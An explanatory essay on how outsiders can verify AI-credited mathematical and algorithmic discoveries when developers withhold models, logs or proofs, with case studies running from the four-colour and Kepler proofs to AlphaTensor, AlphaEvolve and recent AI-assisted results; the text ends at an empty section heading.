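# Verifying AI-claimed discoveries in mathematics and algorithms when developers withhold the evidence

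## What is claimed, what is withheld and what can be checked

AI companies now announce theorems, algorithms and attacks on encryption that they credit to unreleased models. People outside the company often see only part of the evidence, and how much they see varies widely. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function that encodes the prime numbers. He had worked on the proof with Claude, and he released it as about 17 million lines of code that anyone with a large enough computer can check. The communities around the checking software certified it the next day (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in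 some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Almost nobody can check this claim, because the two companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

How much evidence outsiders should ask for depends on which claim they want to accept, and a typical announcement makes several at once.

### Four claims in one announcement

Below, "artifact" means anything a checker could inspect, such as a proof, a program, a dataset, a prompt, a log or the model itself. Announcements tend to make four claims without separating them, and each claim needs its own artifact.

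- The result is true. The artifact is a proof, or a certificate, meaning data that lets a checker confirm the result without repeating the search that found it.
- The result is new and important. Here a checker needs a literature search, plus the judgment of people who know the field.
- An AI found it, with a stated amount of human help. The prompts and the logs of the work bear on this.
- The model can do this regularly. That takes the denominator, the number of problems the model was given, including those it failed to solve.

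Truth is the easiest of these to establish, but a check can cover less than it seems to. In *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) distinguish between the claim in the paper, the artifact that software examines, and the verdict the software returns. The strictest software of this kind is a proof assistant, such as Lean, in which people or AI models write statements and proofs in a formal language for the computer to check. Users have to trust its kernel, the small part that checks each logical step. They also have to trust the translation of the ordinary mathematical text into the formal language, called the formalization, which the kernel doesn't check.

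A misformalization is a formal statement that differs in meaning from the informal theorem. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) gives an example from Fermat's last theorem, which holds that for n greater than 2 no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Mathematicians take the natural numbers here to start at 1. If the formal version lets them start at 0, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a solution, and the proof assistant will correctly accept a proof that the formal version is false. To catch the error, someone who knows the theorem has to read the formal statement and its definitions, which is usually far less work than reading the proof.

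Novelty is harder to check, because no search can prove that a result has never been published. Klowden and Tao describe AI search tools that found solutions to supposedly open problems in obscure papers. Tao then helped start an effort to record such searches on a website of open problems, but the tools began treating the site's reports as authoritative, which hindered further discoveries. A result can also be correct and new without being important. No journal would publish the product of two random fifty-digit numbers, for example, even though it is almost certainly new.

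Announcements are often vaguest about the amount of human help. According to the December statement, researchers found the weaknesses "while testing unreleased models". The headline of ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) credits the models. Both descriptions could be fair, but without prompts or logs a reader cannot tell how much the researchers did and how much the models did. The word "autonomous" does not clarify much either. At the highest level of autonomy on the scale in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to working with AI in mathematics and machine learning, a person still brings the idea, outlines the plan, reads the interim reports, changes the priorities and decides what merits publication. Torres cites the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, who compares Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most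 of them from a single prompt. Even if every proof is correct, these are very different kinds of evidence about what a model can do unaided.

A log helps, but it is weaker evidence than a proof. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a group that had gathered over 600 replies from mathematicians asks AI companies to publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. Outsiders must still trust the company that the log is complete, because it would not show a hint that a researcher gave in another session. Even a complete log cannot be reduced to a single number for the AI's contribution. Eigner and colleagues refuse to compute an overall "AI share", arguing that one conceptual correction and thousands of lines of generated code have no common unit.

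To judge how regularly a model succeeds, readers need to know how many problems it tried and how many attempts it made at each. Ten solved problems are impressive if the model tried twenty and much less so if it tried ten thousand, and a developer can announce a solution that the model found only once in a thousand runs. Public records seldom include either number. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, examines a public register of AI work on the problems of Paul Erdős, who left hundreds of open questions. The register credits around 60 results to AI alone and well over 100 to people and AI together, but doesn't count the problems attempted. The survey also covers a project that screened 700 Erdős conjectures and reported on 13. It warns against reading this as a success rate of just under 2%, because the 13 include answers that the AI retrieved from existing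 papers, and the 700 were labeled open in a database, which does not mean that anyone had confirmed each one was.

### Verification and reproduction

Verification means checking that a result is correct, while reproduction means obtaining it again by running the process said to have produced it. In much of experimental science the two are hard to separate, because the usual way to check a finding is to repeat the experiment. In mathematics, verification does not require reproduction. A checker needs only the statement and the proof, whether the proof came from a person, a secret model or a lucky guess.

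The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, includes among the discipline's basic values that, in principle, nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a mathematical argument. Published proofs from secret models can meet that standard, at least for checking. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compiled 96 projects from OpenAI's public library of AI-written proofs and measured their structure without needing the model that wrote them. The proofs were repetitive. They achieved 31% of the shortening available from proving each repeated piece once and reusing it, compared with 73% for Mathlib, the main library of Lean proofs. So outsiders can learn a good deal about a model's output, including things the developer may not have advertised.

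Readers cannot verify a claim about the model from its output alone. A correct proof shows only that some process, with an unknown human contribution, produced it at least once. Finding out how often the model succeeds requires running it again on other problems. Even with full access, this takes many runs, because language models usually give different answers to the same prompt.

Without access, the best substitute is a challenge test, in which outsiders set new problems and the solutions demonstrate an ability without revealing the method. In 1535 Niccolò Tartaglia won a public contest by solving thirty problems that a rival had set, most or all of them cubic equations, and he kept his technique secret for years afterwards. More recently, *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) tested several AI systems on ten problems that had come up in the contributors' own research, and published the human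 solutions, the AI solutions, the referee reports and the logs. Ten problems give only a rough estimate of a system's ability, however. If a system solved five of them, and the ten are treated as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 19% to 81%.

Reproducing a result does not verify it, because a model can make the same mistake twice. Eigner and colleagues similarly argue that when one AI checks another, the two will agree if they misread the claim in the same way.

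### Four kinds of result

What a checker does, and what a developer can keep back without making the check impossible, depends on the kind of result.

A theorem is a general statement, often about infinitely many cases, with a proof that covers them all. For example, 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n. Checking the first million values would not prove this for the next one. To prove it, we can write n³ − n as (n − 1) × n × (n + 1). Of three consecutive whole numbers, one is a multiple of 3 and at least one is even, so 6 divides the product. Eigner and colleagues tested this claim in three programs, including Lean and MATLAB, a program for numerical and symbolic computation. Lean proved it. MATLAB at first returned "Unable to prove", then succeeded after the AI agent split the problem into six cases. The argument that six cases are enough was in a code comment, which MATLAB did not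 check, so the two successful checks covered slightly different things.

A construction or counterexample is a single object with a stated property. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured, in effect, that no four positive fifth powers add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found by computer search that

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

Both sides equal 61,917,364,224. The five numbers are a certificate, and a reader can confirm them with a pocket calculator without knowing anything about the search. This kind of claim is the easiest for a skeptic to accept, because a bug in the search program could produce numbers that fail the check but could not make a false equation pass it. A claim that these are the smallest such numbers would again be a theorem, requiring an argument about all the smaller ones.

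An algorithm with a proved cost comes with two things to check: that it gives the right answer on every input, and that it never takes more than a stated number of steps. The schoolbook way to multiply two two-digit numbers, 10a + b and 10c + d, uses four small multiplications. Anatoly Karatsuba noticed in 1960 that three are enough:

(10a + b)(10c + d) = 100ac + 10[(a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd] + bd.

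The three products are ac, bd and (a + b)(c + d). For 23 × 45 they are 8, 15 and 45, which gives 800 + 220 + 15 = 1,035. When long numbers are split into halves and the trick is repeated, the work for n digits grows roughly as n to the power 1.585, compared with n² for the school method. A checker can confirm all of this on paper.

A proved or calculated operation count may still be a poor guide to practical use. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports on a paper Anthropic published on 30 November about ways a quantum computer could attack two new encryption standards. The attack would need many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe, so nobody will ever test it by running it, and only the calculation can be checked.

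Finally, a developer may say that an algorithm works better in practice. Suppose a new program packs a delivery firm's parcels into 3% fewer vans than the old one did, on last year's orders. There is no proof to read, so a checker needs both programs, the orders and the time each program was allowed. Even a perfect rerun covers only those orders, and next year's parcels might be a different shape. Eigner and colleagues reserve the word "proved" for general proofs and exact certificates, so they would not apply it to a result like this. Secrecy also does the most damage to checking this kind of claim, because without the code or the data an outsider has only the developer's number.

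### Degrees of withholding

The table runs from the least secrecy to the most. Each row adds to what the developer keeps back in the rows above it.

| The developer keeps back | Outsiders can still check | Outsiders have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Truth and novelty; the published record of the work | Whether the model would succeed again |
| Also the prompts and logs | Truth and novelty | Also the amount of human help |
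| Also the code or data | Any written proof that does not depend on them | Also computed steps and performance in practice |
| Also the proof | Whether the exact statement is new, and whether it conflicts with known results | Also truth, unless they can prove or refute the statement themselves |
| Also the exact statement | Almost nothing | Nearly everything |

Everything needed to check whether the Riemann proof is correct is public. However, Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the proof came with no paper, only Lean source code and a four-page note. According to Torres, Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. People checking the proof could establish that the theorem holds while having very little idea why.

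Two cryptographic tools, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, also let a developer give outsiders some assurance about an artifact while keeping it hidden. A commitment is a published value that fixes a hidden text so that nobody can change it later. It is usually a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text. If a company publishes the hash of a proof today and the proof itself next year, anyone can confirm that the two match. Until the proof is published, the hash gives no evidence that it is correct, because the hash of a wrong proof looks just like the hash of a right one. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a claim holds, or that someone has an object with stated properties, and it reveals nothing else. A developer could use one to show that it has a working program without publishing the program.

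The December announcement, in the bottom row, differs in kind from the others because it gives no exact statement of what was found. A skeptical mathematician can look for a counterexample to a precise statement even when the proof is withheld. Without such a statement, a zero-knowledge proof is impossible, and a commitment gives outsiders nothing to test before it is opened. CircleID's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Cryptographic Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* notes that the affected algorithms remain undisclosed. Anthropic and OpenAI do say that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. They do not estimate the resources an attack would need, and their statement does not make clear whether the two companies found the same weakness.

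## The four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture

Even when authors publish everything, the evidence can be too long for anyone to check. Mathematicians met this problem with Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem and Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which both relied on huge computer calculations. Poonen (2018) describes such work as a collaboration in which people reduce a theorem to many cases or a long computation, and a computer carries it out. The disputes over both proofs took decades to settle, even though none of the authors was hiding anything.

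### How the four-colour proof works

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries sharing a stretch of border have the same colour. Each country has to be in one piece, and countries that meet only at a point may share a colour. Francis Guthrie proposed the theorem in 1852 while colouring the counties of England. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood pointed out a fatal mistake in it eleven years later. Appel and Haken still followed Kempe's basic plan, which Wilson (2016) explains in detail in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*.

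Suppose the theorem is false. Then some maps need five colours, and we can pick one with as few countries as possible, so that four colours are enough for every map with fewer countries. We can also assume that exactly three countries meet at each corner. The aim is to show that this map cannot exist.

An unavoidable set is a list of arrangements of countries, called configurations, at least one of which appears in every such map. The simplest example has four configurations, which are single countries with two, three, four and five sides. To show that this set is unavoidable, we can assign the number 6 − k to each country with k sides. Euler's formula implies that these numbers add up to 12, so at least one country has a positive number and therefore fewer than six sides.

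A configuration is reducible if we can extend any four-colouring of the rest of the map to cover it, perhaps after some recolouring. A three-sided country is reducible because its neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one free. The smallest bad map can't contain such a country, because we could remove the country, four-colour the smaller map that remains, and then put it back in the spare colour. If every configuration in an unavoidable set is reducible, the smallest bad map would have to contain one of them, which is impossible. So no bad map exists, and the theorem is true.

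Kempe thought the four simple shapes were enough. The pentagon is the difficult one, because its five neighbours may use all four colours. To free a colour, Kempe picked two colours, say red and green, started from a red neighbour, and swapped the two colours throughout the connected patch of red and green countries containing it. One swap always leaves a valid colouring, but Kempe made two at once, and Heawood showed that this can give two neighbouring countries the same colour.

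Later mathematicians replaced the single pentagon with larger configurations. In 1913 George Birkhoff showed that a cluster of four pentagons is reducible. A ring of six countries surrounds the cluster, and there are 31 ways to colour this ring, not counting renamings of the colours. Sixteen extend directly to the cluster, and exchanges turn the other fifteen into colourings that do. A ring of fourteen countries has 199,291 colourings, which is why the problem needed a computer.

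Heinrich Heesch supplied a systematic way to prove that larger sets are unavoidable. He gave each country with k sides an electric charge of 6 − k and moved charge between countries, keeping the total at 12. For example, suppose a map has no country with fewer than five sides, and no pentagon touches another pentagon or a hexagon. Each pentagon starts with a charge of 1 and gives a fifth of it to each of its five neighbours, all of which have at least seven sides. This leaves the pentagons with zero charge. Hexagons start at zero and stay there. A seven-sided country starts at −1. At most three of its neighbours can be pentagons, because pentagons don't touch, so it ends at −2/5 or below. Countries with more sides also stay negative. No country has a positive charge, yet the total is still 12, which is impossible. So every map contains a country with fewer than five sides, a pair of touching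 pentagons, or a pentagon touching a hexagon.

### What Appel and Haken computed and what they checked by hand

Heesch expected to need about ten thousand configurations, and estimated that testing them might take 50,000 hours of computer time. In September 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto, who ran the computer centre at Brookhaven National Laboratory, proved that the theorem would follow if one configuration was reducible in a certain sense. Heesch recognized it from his list of configurations that had passed the test. Shimamoto asked for a fresh check, which ran for 26 hours and showed that the configuration wasn't reducible in that sense.

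Appel and Haken spent most of their effort on the rules for moving charge. They kept adjusting them until the unavoidable set contained only configurations with rings of fourteen countries or fewer, and finished with 487 rules. They applied the final rules by hand, examining about 10,000 neighbourhoods in which some charge stayed positive. The computer took about 1,200 hours to test some 2,000 configurations for reducibility. Appel and Haken estimated that checking the output for one of the harder configurations by hand would take five years of full-time work. If the computer had not proved a configuration reducible within a fixed time, they dropped it and looked for a replacement.

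Because Appel and Haken could replace configurations, their proof was much sturdier than Shimamoto's shortcut, which depended entirely on one test. Appel's daughter Laurel spent a month checking 700 pages of the hand-worked part and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typing errors. She corrected all but fifty herself, and the rest took five days.

The proof appeared in 1977 with 450 extra pages on microfiche. One of the referees, Frank Allaire, had been close to finishing a proof of his own and had better methods for testing reducibility. The hand-worked part was harder to referee. In the early 1980s Ulrich Schmidt, a German engineering student, checked about 40% of it for a master's thesis and found a mistake that took Haken two weeks to repair. Rumours then spread that the whole proof had collapsed. Appel and Haken answered them in a 1986 article and published a corrected version of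 the proof as a book in 1989. Apart from the mistake Schmidt found, Wilson reports only one wrongly drawn configuration and some misprints.

### Was it a proof or an experiment?

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that people knew the four-colour theorem in a different way from earlier theorems. Secco and Pereira (2017) reconstruct his argument in *Proofs Versus Experiments*. A traditional proof convinces people, can be written out in formal logic, and is surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it. Nobody could go through the four-colour theorem's reducibility calculations in a lifetime. We believe their outcome because we trust computers, and that trust depends on physical facts, such as whether the hardware works. Tymoczko concluded that running the program was an experiment. The theorem would then be the first mathematics known from experience, and mathematicians would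 have to change what they mean by "proof".

Secco and Pereira object that Tymoczko uses "survey" sometimes to mean grasping how the steps together prove the theorem and sometimes to mean checking every step. The four-colour proof can be surveyed in the first sense, since its overall plan fits on a page, but not in the second.

Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. When a mathematician can't follow a colleague's argument, we don't say that the colleague has invented a new kind of proof, and Teller saw no reason to treat a computer differently. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that the calculation was partly empirical but denied that this was new, because calculating on paper is partly empirical too. The mathematician Swart, who had worked with Allaire on the rival proof, argued that all mathematical truths are a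 priori, however people reach them, and added that computers, unlike people, don't get tired or lose concentration (Swart 1980).

The history of the problem supports Detlefsen and Luker. Kempe's proof was short, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years although it was wrong. Klowden and Tao write that mistakes are common in the published literature, and that referees of very long papers often don't check every line unless the result is especially important. The logician Dag Prawitz later took a middle position that seems right. He agreed with Tymoczko that our knowledge of the theorem is partly empirical, but he didn't think this made it less secure, because a computer's report can be more trustworthy than a person's.

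In 1984 Appel gave a more practical answer, that anyone who doubted the calculation could write a program, type in the configurations and run it. Writing a new program matters. Gonthier observes in *Formal Proof* that running the same code several times on the same input is weak evidence, because it cannot reveal programmer error, the most common kind of mistake.

### New programs and a formal proof

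Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check the Appel–Haken proof and gave up after about a week. They worried less about the computer than about the part that people were supposed to be able to check by hand. Thomas complains in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that, as far as he knew, nobody had independently verified even that part. The four spent a year finding their own proof on the same general plan. The version they published in 1997 needed 633 configurations and 32 rules, and a computer did both the reducibility tests and the argument that the set is unavoidable.

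They put the programs and data online. Thomas says readers can check the computer work by writing their own programs, or by downloading the originals and confirming that these do what the paper describes. His student Tom Fowler verified the reducibility part, and another student, Christopher Carl Heckman, rewrote the other part in a different programming language. Gašper Fijavž, a student of the mathematician Bojan Mohar, confirmed both parts with independent programs. The whole check took a few hours on an ordinary computer. It used only whole numbers, so rounding could not cause an error. A processor or compiler fault still could, but the same wrong answer would have had to appear on every system tried. Thomas considers this far less likely than a person making a mistake while checking the same number of cases.

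Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, and his collaborators finished formalizing the whole theorem in the proof assistant Coq in 2005. They had set out in 2000 to prove only that part of the 1997 code was correct. They succeeded, but they then had to ask whether they had stated correctly what the code was supposed to do, so they formalized the whole theorem to settle the question. Gonthier reports in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* that the proof has about 60,000 lines and that Coq took three days to check it. To be sure that it proves the right theorem, a person has to read the theorem's statement, along with about 30 lines defining maps and colourings and about 200 lines defining the real numbers. Coq's kernel checks the logic of everything else.

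Gonthier reused the 633 configurations and the 32 rules but wrote new algorithms. He proved in Coq that whenever his program for testing reducibility returns "true" for a configuration, that configuration is reducible. He could then run the program inside Coq. One configuration with a ring of fourteen would have required writing out more than 20 million cases, but Coq checked it in an hour. Users still have to trust the processor, the operating system, the compiler and Coq itself, but many other people use and test these for unrelated work.

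Steinberger's proof in *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009) needed far more configurations than the proof by Robertson and colleagues because he allowed only the simplest test of reducibility.

| Proof | Configurations | Rules for moving charge | Largest ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appel and Haken, preprint, 1976 | 1,936 | – | 14 |
| Appel and Haken, published, 1977 | 1,482 | 487 | 14 |
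| Robertson and colleagues, 1997 | 633 | 32 | 14 |
| Gonthier, 2005 | the same 633 | the same 32 | 14 |
| Steinberger, 2009 | 2,822 | 42 | 16 |

Appel and Haken shortened their first list of configurations by removing repeats and any configuration that contained a smaller one from the list, and later cut it to 1,405. Other accounts of their proof give different totals, with 1,476 in Thomas and 1,834 in Cook's *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* (2026). The exact number doesn't affect the theorem, since any unavoidable set proves the theorem if all its members are reducible.

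### The complaint that the proof explains nothing

Many mathematicians who believed the theorem still disliked the proof. When Haken presented it in Toronto in the summer of 1976, one member of the audience expected an ovation but heard only polite applause. The head of one mathematics department refused to let Appel and Haken meet the graduate students. He feared that no first-rate mathematician would now look for a satisfactory proof, because the credit for being first was already taken. Ian Stewart, a mathematician and popular writer, called the result "a kind of monstrous coincidence". The proof shows that a suitable set of configurations exists by displaying one.

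Better checking can't answer this objection. Cook writes that everyone now accepts the theorem, but that there is still no proof a person could read and see why four colours are enough. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, judges the proof less harshly, because people devised the strategy and the computer did only the tedious part. He quotes Haken, who said in 1978 that the computer could print the full proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?" Both views are reasonable, because a reader can understand why an unavoidable set of reducible configurations would prove the theorem without knowing why such a set exists.

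Understanding a proof can also give some assurance that it is correct. Klowden and Tao argue that a local error is more likely to be repairable when the proof has a clear strategy. Appel and Haken had this kind of assurance because they understood how to replace a configuration that failed. Gonthier got some understanding from formalization itself. Having to spell out every step led him to what he believed was a new definition of a planar map, using only finite combinatorial objects. This definition was a mathematical gain, but it did not explain Stewart's coincidence.

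### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls fills a larger share of space than the usual grocer's stack of oranges, which fills about 74%. Hales reduced this to a finite problem. A denser packing would have to contain a ball whose near neighbours form one of several thousand patterns. For each pattern, a computer showed that it could not be dense enough by solving linear programs, which find the largest value a quantity can take under linear constraints. Hales also needed hundreds of inequalities between real numbers, so rounding errors could have invalidated the proof, a risk that the proof of the four-colour theorem had not faced.

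Hales submitted the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. According to Riehl's *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*, twelve referees worked on it for four years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all the computer calculations. They did not derive the 99% from a count of checked steps. Robert MacPherson, the editor handling the paper, told Hales that the referees had no energy left for the problem and would never be able to certify the proof completely. The *Annals* published it anyway in 2005. The unabridged version ran to 339 pages, with about 3 gigabytes of computer files.

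The editors of the *Annals of Mathematics* have a general policy for such cases, which they state on the journal's *Editorial Board* page. They will consider computer-assisted proofs of "exceptionally important mathematical theorems". Referees check the human part in the traditional way. They may not check the computer part line by line, but they examine what the authors did to prevent errors, and the editors give examples of suitable measures. Authors can control rounding errors with interval arithmetic, which replaces each rounded number with lower and upper bounds that are certain to contain the true value. They can guard against programming mistakes by writing transparent code and running consistency checks, and against machine faults by repeating the calculation. The journal prints the human part and keeps the code, its documentation and the output on its website.

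The *Annals* editors ask for "surveyable" code, meaning that an interested person can readily check that it does essentially what the authors claim. This is a much easier standard to meet than Tymoczko's, because people need to be able to survey only the program and not the calculation. The statement doesn't require a second program or mention proof assistants. Other publishers have similar rules. The American Mathematical Society's *Guidelines for the Submission, Refereeing and Publication of Computer-Assisted Proofs* (2017) ask that independent researchers be able to examine all the relevant calculations, and the London Mathematical Society's *Computer Aided Proofs* (2024) requires authors to release any code that a proof depends on. The *Annals of Mathematics*' *Submission Guidelines* now also include a separate AI policy, which requires authors to declare any use of AI and identify each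 idea or proof it contributed. Authors remain fully responsible for correctness.

Hales was not satisfied with 99% certainty, so in 2003 he launched Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof. He and his collaborators completed the proof in August 2014, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle, and published it in 2017 in a paper with 22 authors. Most of the computing went into the inequalities, which they split into more than 23,000 smaller ones. Proving these in HOL Light on Microsoft's cloud computers took about 5,000 processor-hours, or less than a week with 32 processors working at once.

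The main theorem in HOL Light is that the Kepler conjecture is true if all the inequalities hold and the list of patterns is complete. Separate runs of HOL Light proved the inequalities, and Isabelle proved that the list was complete. Neither kernel could check that the statement about the list meant the same thing in both systems, so a person had to confirm it.

### Which checks need the original files

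Open code and independent programs removed most of the doubt about the four-colour theorem. Gonthier wrote that the proof by Robertson and colleagues, together with Appel and Haken's corrected book, had cleared up most doubts before he began his formal proof. His proof addressed the rest. The referees were not certain that the proof of the Kepler conjecture was correct, and a later formal proof settled the matter.

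A checker needs the original program to read or rerun it, but not to write a new one. Fijavž needed the 633 configurations, the 32 rules and an explanation of the method, but could have done without the original code. The configurations and rules work like a certificate. Robertson and colleagues found many of their rules by trial and error, and keeping the failed attempts secret would not have made the proof harder to check. If they had withheld the configurations or the rules, a checker would have had to search for a new set. That search took Robertson and colleagues a year, after they found Appel and Haken's set too hard to verify.

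Formalizing a proof requires a detailed argument but not the original programs, and Gonthier replaced the ones he started from. Flyspeck took eleven years even though Hales already had a complete proof of his own. Once a formal proof exists, outsiders need its files to run the check themselves. If Gonthier had announced only that Coq accepted his proof, they would have had to trust him about both the result of the check and the content of the formal statement.

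## Matrix multiplication and chip placement

Some computer searches produce an object that a reader can check line by line, without the long argument that the four-colour proof needed to turn a list of configurations into a theorem. Hardly any argument is needed. Since 2022, Google has announced results of this kind for matrix multiplication, found by AI systems it has kept closed. In 2021 it also claimed that an AI system could lay out computer chips at least as well as people, and researchers were still disputing this four years later. Google withheld a good deal in both cases, but this stopped outsiders from checking the main result only for chip placement.

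### Strassen's seven products

A matrix is a grid of numbers. To multiply two 2 by 2 matrices A and B, we combine the rows of A with the columns of B, so that the top-left entry of the product C is c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁. Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, which makes eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. His method, as Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026) write it out in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, is:

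| Products | Entries of C |
|---|---|
| p₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) | c₁₁ = p₁ + p₄ − p₅ + p₇ |
| p₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁ | c₁₂ = p₃ + p₅ |
| p₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) | c₂₁ = p₂ + p₄ |
| p₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁) | c₂₂ = p₁ − p₂ + p₃ + p₆ |
| p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ | |
| p₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂) | |
| p₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) | |

To check c₁₂, we expand p₃ + p₅ and get a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The two middle terms cancel, which leaves a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, the correct entry. The other three entries work out the same way. These expansions are a complete proof that the method is right for all numbers, and anyone can count the products, so the list is a certificate for both the method's correctness and its number of multiplications.

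A computer can do the same check on longer lists. Each entry of C could contain any of the 16 pairs of an a with a b, so there are 64 coefficients to check. Eight must be 1 and the rest 0. Mathematicians call these conditions the Brent equations. For 4 by 4 matrices there are 4,096 of them, which a laptop can test in a moment. A single wrong sign in the list makes at least one equation fail.

The expansion never swaps the order of an a and a b, so the entries can themselves be matrices, for which the order of multiplication matters. We can therefore multiply two 4 by 4 matrices by cutting each into four 2 by 2 blocks and using the method once on the blocks and again on each product of blocks. This takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. Repeating this for larger matrices reduces the work of multiplying two n by n matrices from about n³ to about n to the power 2.807.

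### AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve

For half a century, nobody found a way to multiply 4 by 4 matrices with fewer than 49 products. In 2022 Google's AI company DeepMind published AlphaTensor, a system that treats the search as a single-player game. The player starts with the table of coefficients that a correct method must produce. Each move subtracts the contribution of one product, and the aim is to reach a table of zeros in as few moves as possible. AlphaTensor found a method with 47 products, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. DeepMind released the lists of products and code for loading and testing them, but not the code that trained the system.

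Outsiders could still build on the lists. AlphaTensor had also reduced the number of products for 5 by 5 matrices in the same arithmetic from 98 to 96. Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reduced it to 95 by transforming the published method step by step. Four years later, a method with 47 products for 4 by 4 matrices is easy to find. The program in *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F_2* (2026) reached 47 from the school method in an average of 2.6 seconds at its best setting.

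In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced a method that uses 48 products to multiply matrices of complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1. AlphaEvolve, the system that found it, keeps a collection of computer programs. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, a language model repeatedly rewrites some of the better programs, and an automatic evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. Google again published the list of products and kept the system closed.

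The list was correct, but the announcement overstated its novelty by calling it the first improvement on Strassen in this setting for 56 years. Checking the 48 products could not have revealed that Igor Kaporin had published a 48-product method for complex matrices in November 2024. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) acknowledges his result in a footnote.

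The number 48 also means little without the exact statement. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd noticed that a row (a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄) times a column (b₁, b₂, b₃, b₄) equals

(a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) + (a₃ + b₄)(a₄ + b₃) − (a₁a₂ + a₃a₄) − (b₁b₂ + b₃b₄).

The first two products are different for each of the 16 entries, which makes 32. One of the last two brackets depends only on the row and the other only on the column, so they add 8 products for the four rows and 8 for the four columns. The total is 48, and the method works for complex numbers. But Winograd's identity assumes that b₂a₂ = a₂b₂, which fails when the entries are blocks, so the method can't be applied recursively to larger matrices the way Strassen's can. AlphaEvolve's result was interesting because its method doesn't need this assumption, but a headline about "48 multiplications for 4 by 4 complex matrices" leaves that out.

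Later work made AlphaEvolve's list more useful than Kaporin's. For any invertible matrices U, V and W,

AB = U[(U⁻¹AV)(V⁻¹BW)]W⁻¹.

We can therefore apply a known method to the two matrices in round brackets and then undo the change, which gives a new method with the same number of products. Dumas and colleagues found a choice of U, V and W that removes the complex numbers from AlphaEvolve's method and leaves only fractions. They attached a file with a command that readers can run to verify it. Moran and colleagues then worked out a general procedure that either finds such a change or proves that none exists. They showed that no such change can turn Kaporin's method into one with real numbers, so the two 48-product methods are different. They also showed that AlphaEvolve's method has no equivalent that uses only whole numbers, and none of this work required access to AlphaEvolve.

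As of late 2026, the best methods for multiplying 4 by 4 matrices still use 48 products in general, or 47 in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Researchers are now reducing the number of additions and other fast operations. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) reduces the count to 204, and *Fast matrix multiplication* (2026) cites a version by Sidebottom with 201. A list of the products can prove that 48 are enough, but it can't rule out a general method that uses 47.

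OpenAI has also worked on the exponent of matrix multiplication, which is the smallest power of n that the number of operations needed to multiply two n by n matrices can approach as n grows. The best known upper bound was about 2.371 in 2024, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a 111-page preprint claiming that the exponent is exactly 9/4. According to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, OpenAI reports a Lean formalization of the result for methods that never divide. OpenAI had already released the part of the result showing that the exponent is at most 9/4 on 2 October. Rafael Pass soon gave an independent constructive proof of that bound, and Shpilka (2026) published an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.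 The theorem doesn't settle the 4 by 4 case, and Maier expects no effect on practical computing.

### Checking a program that stays hidden

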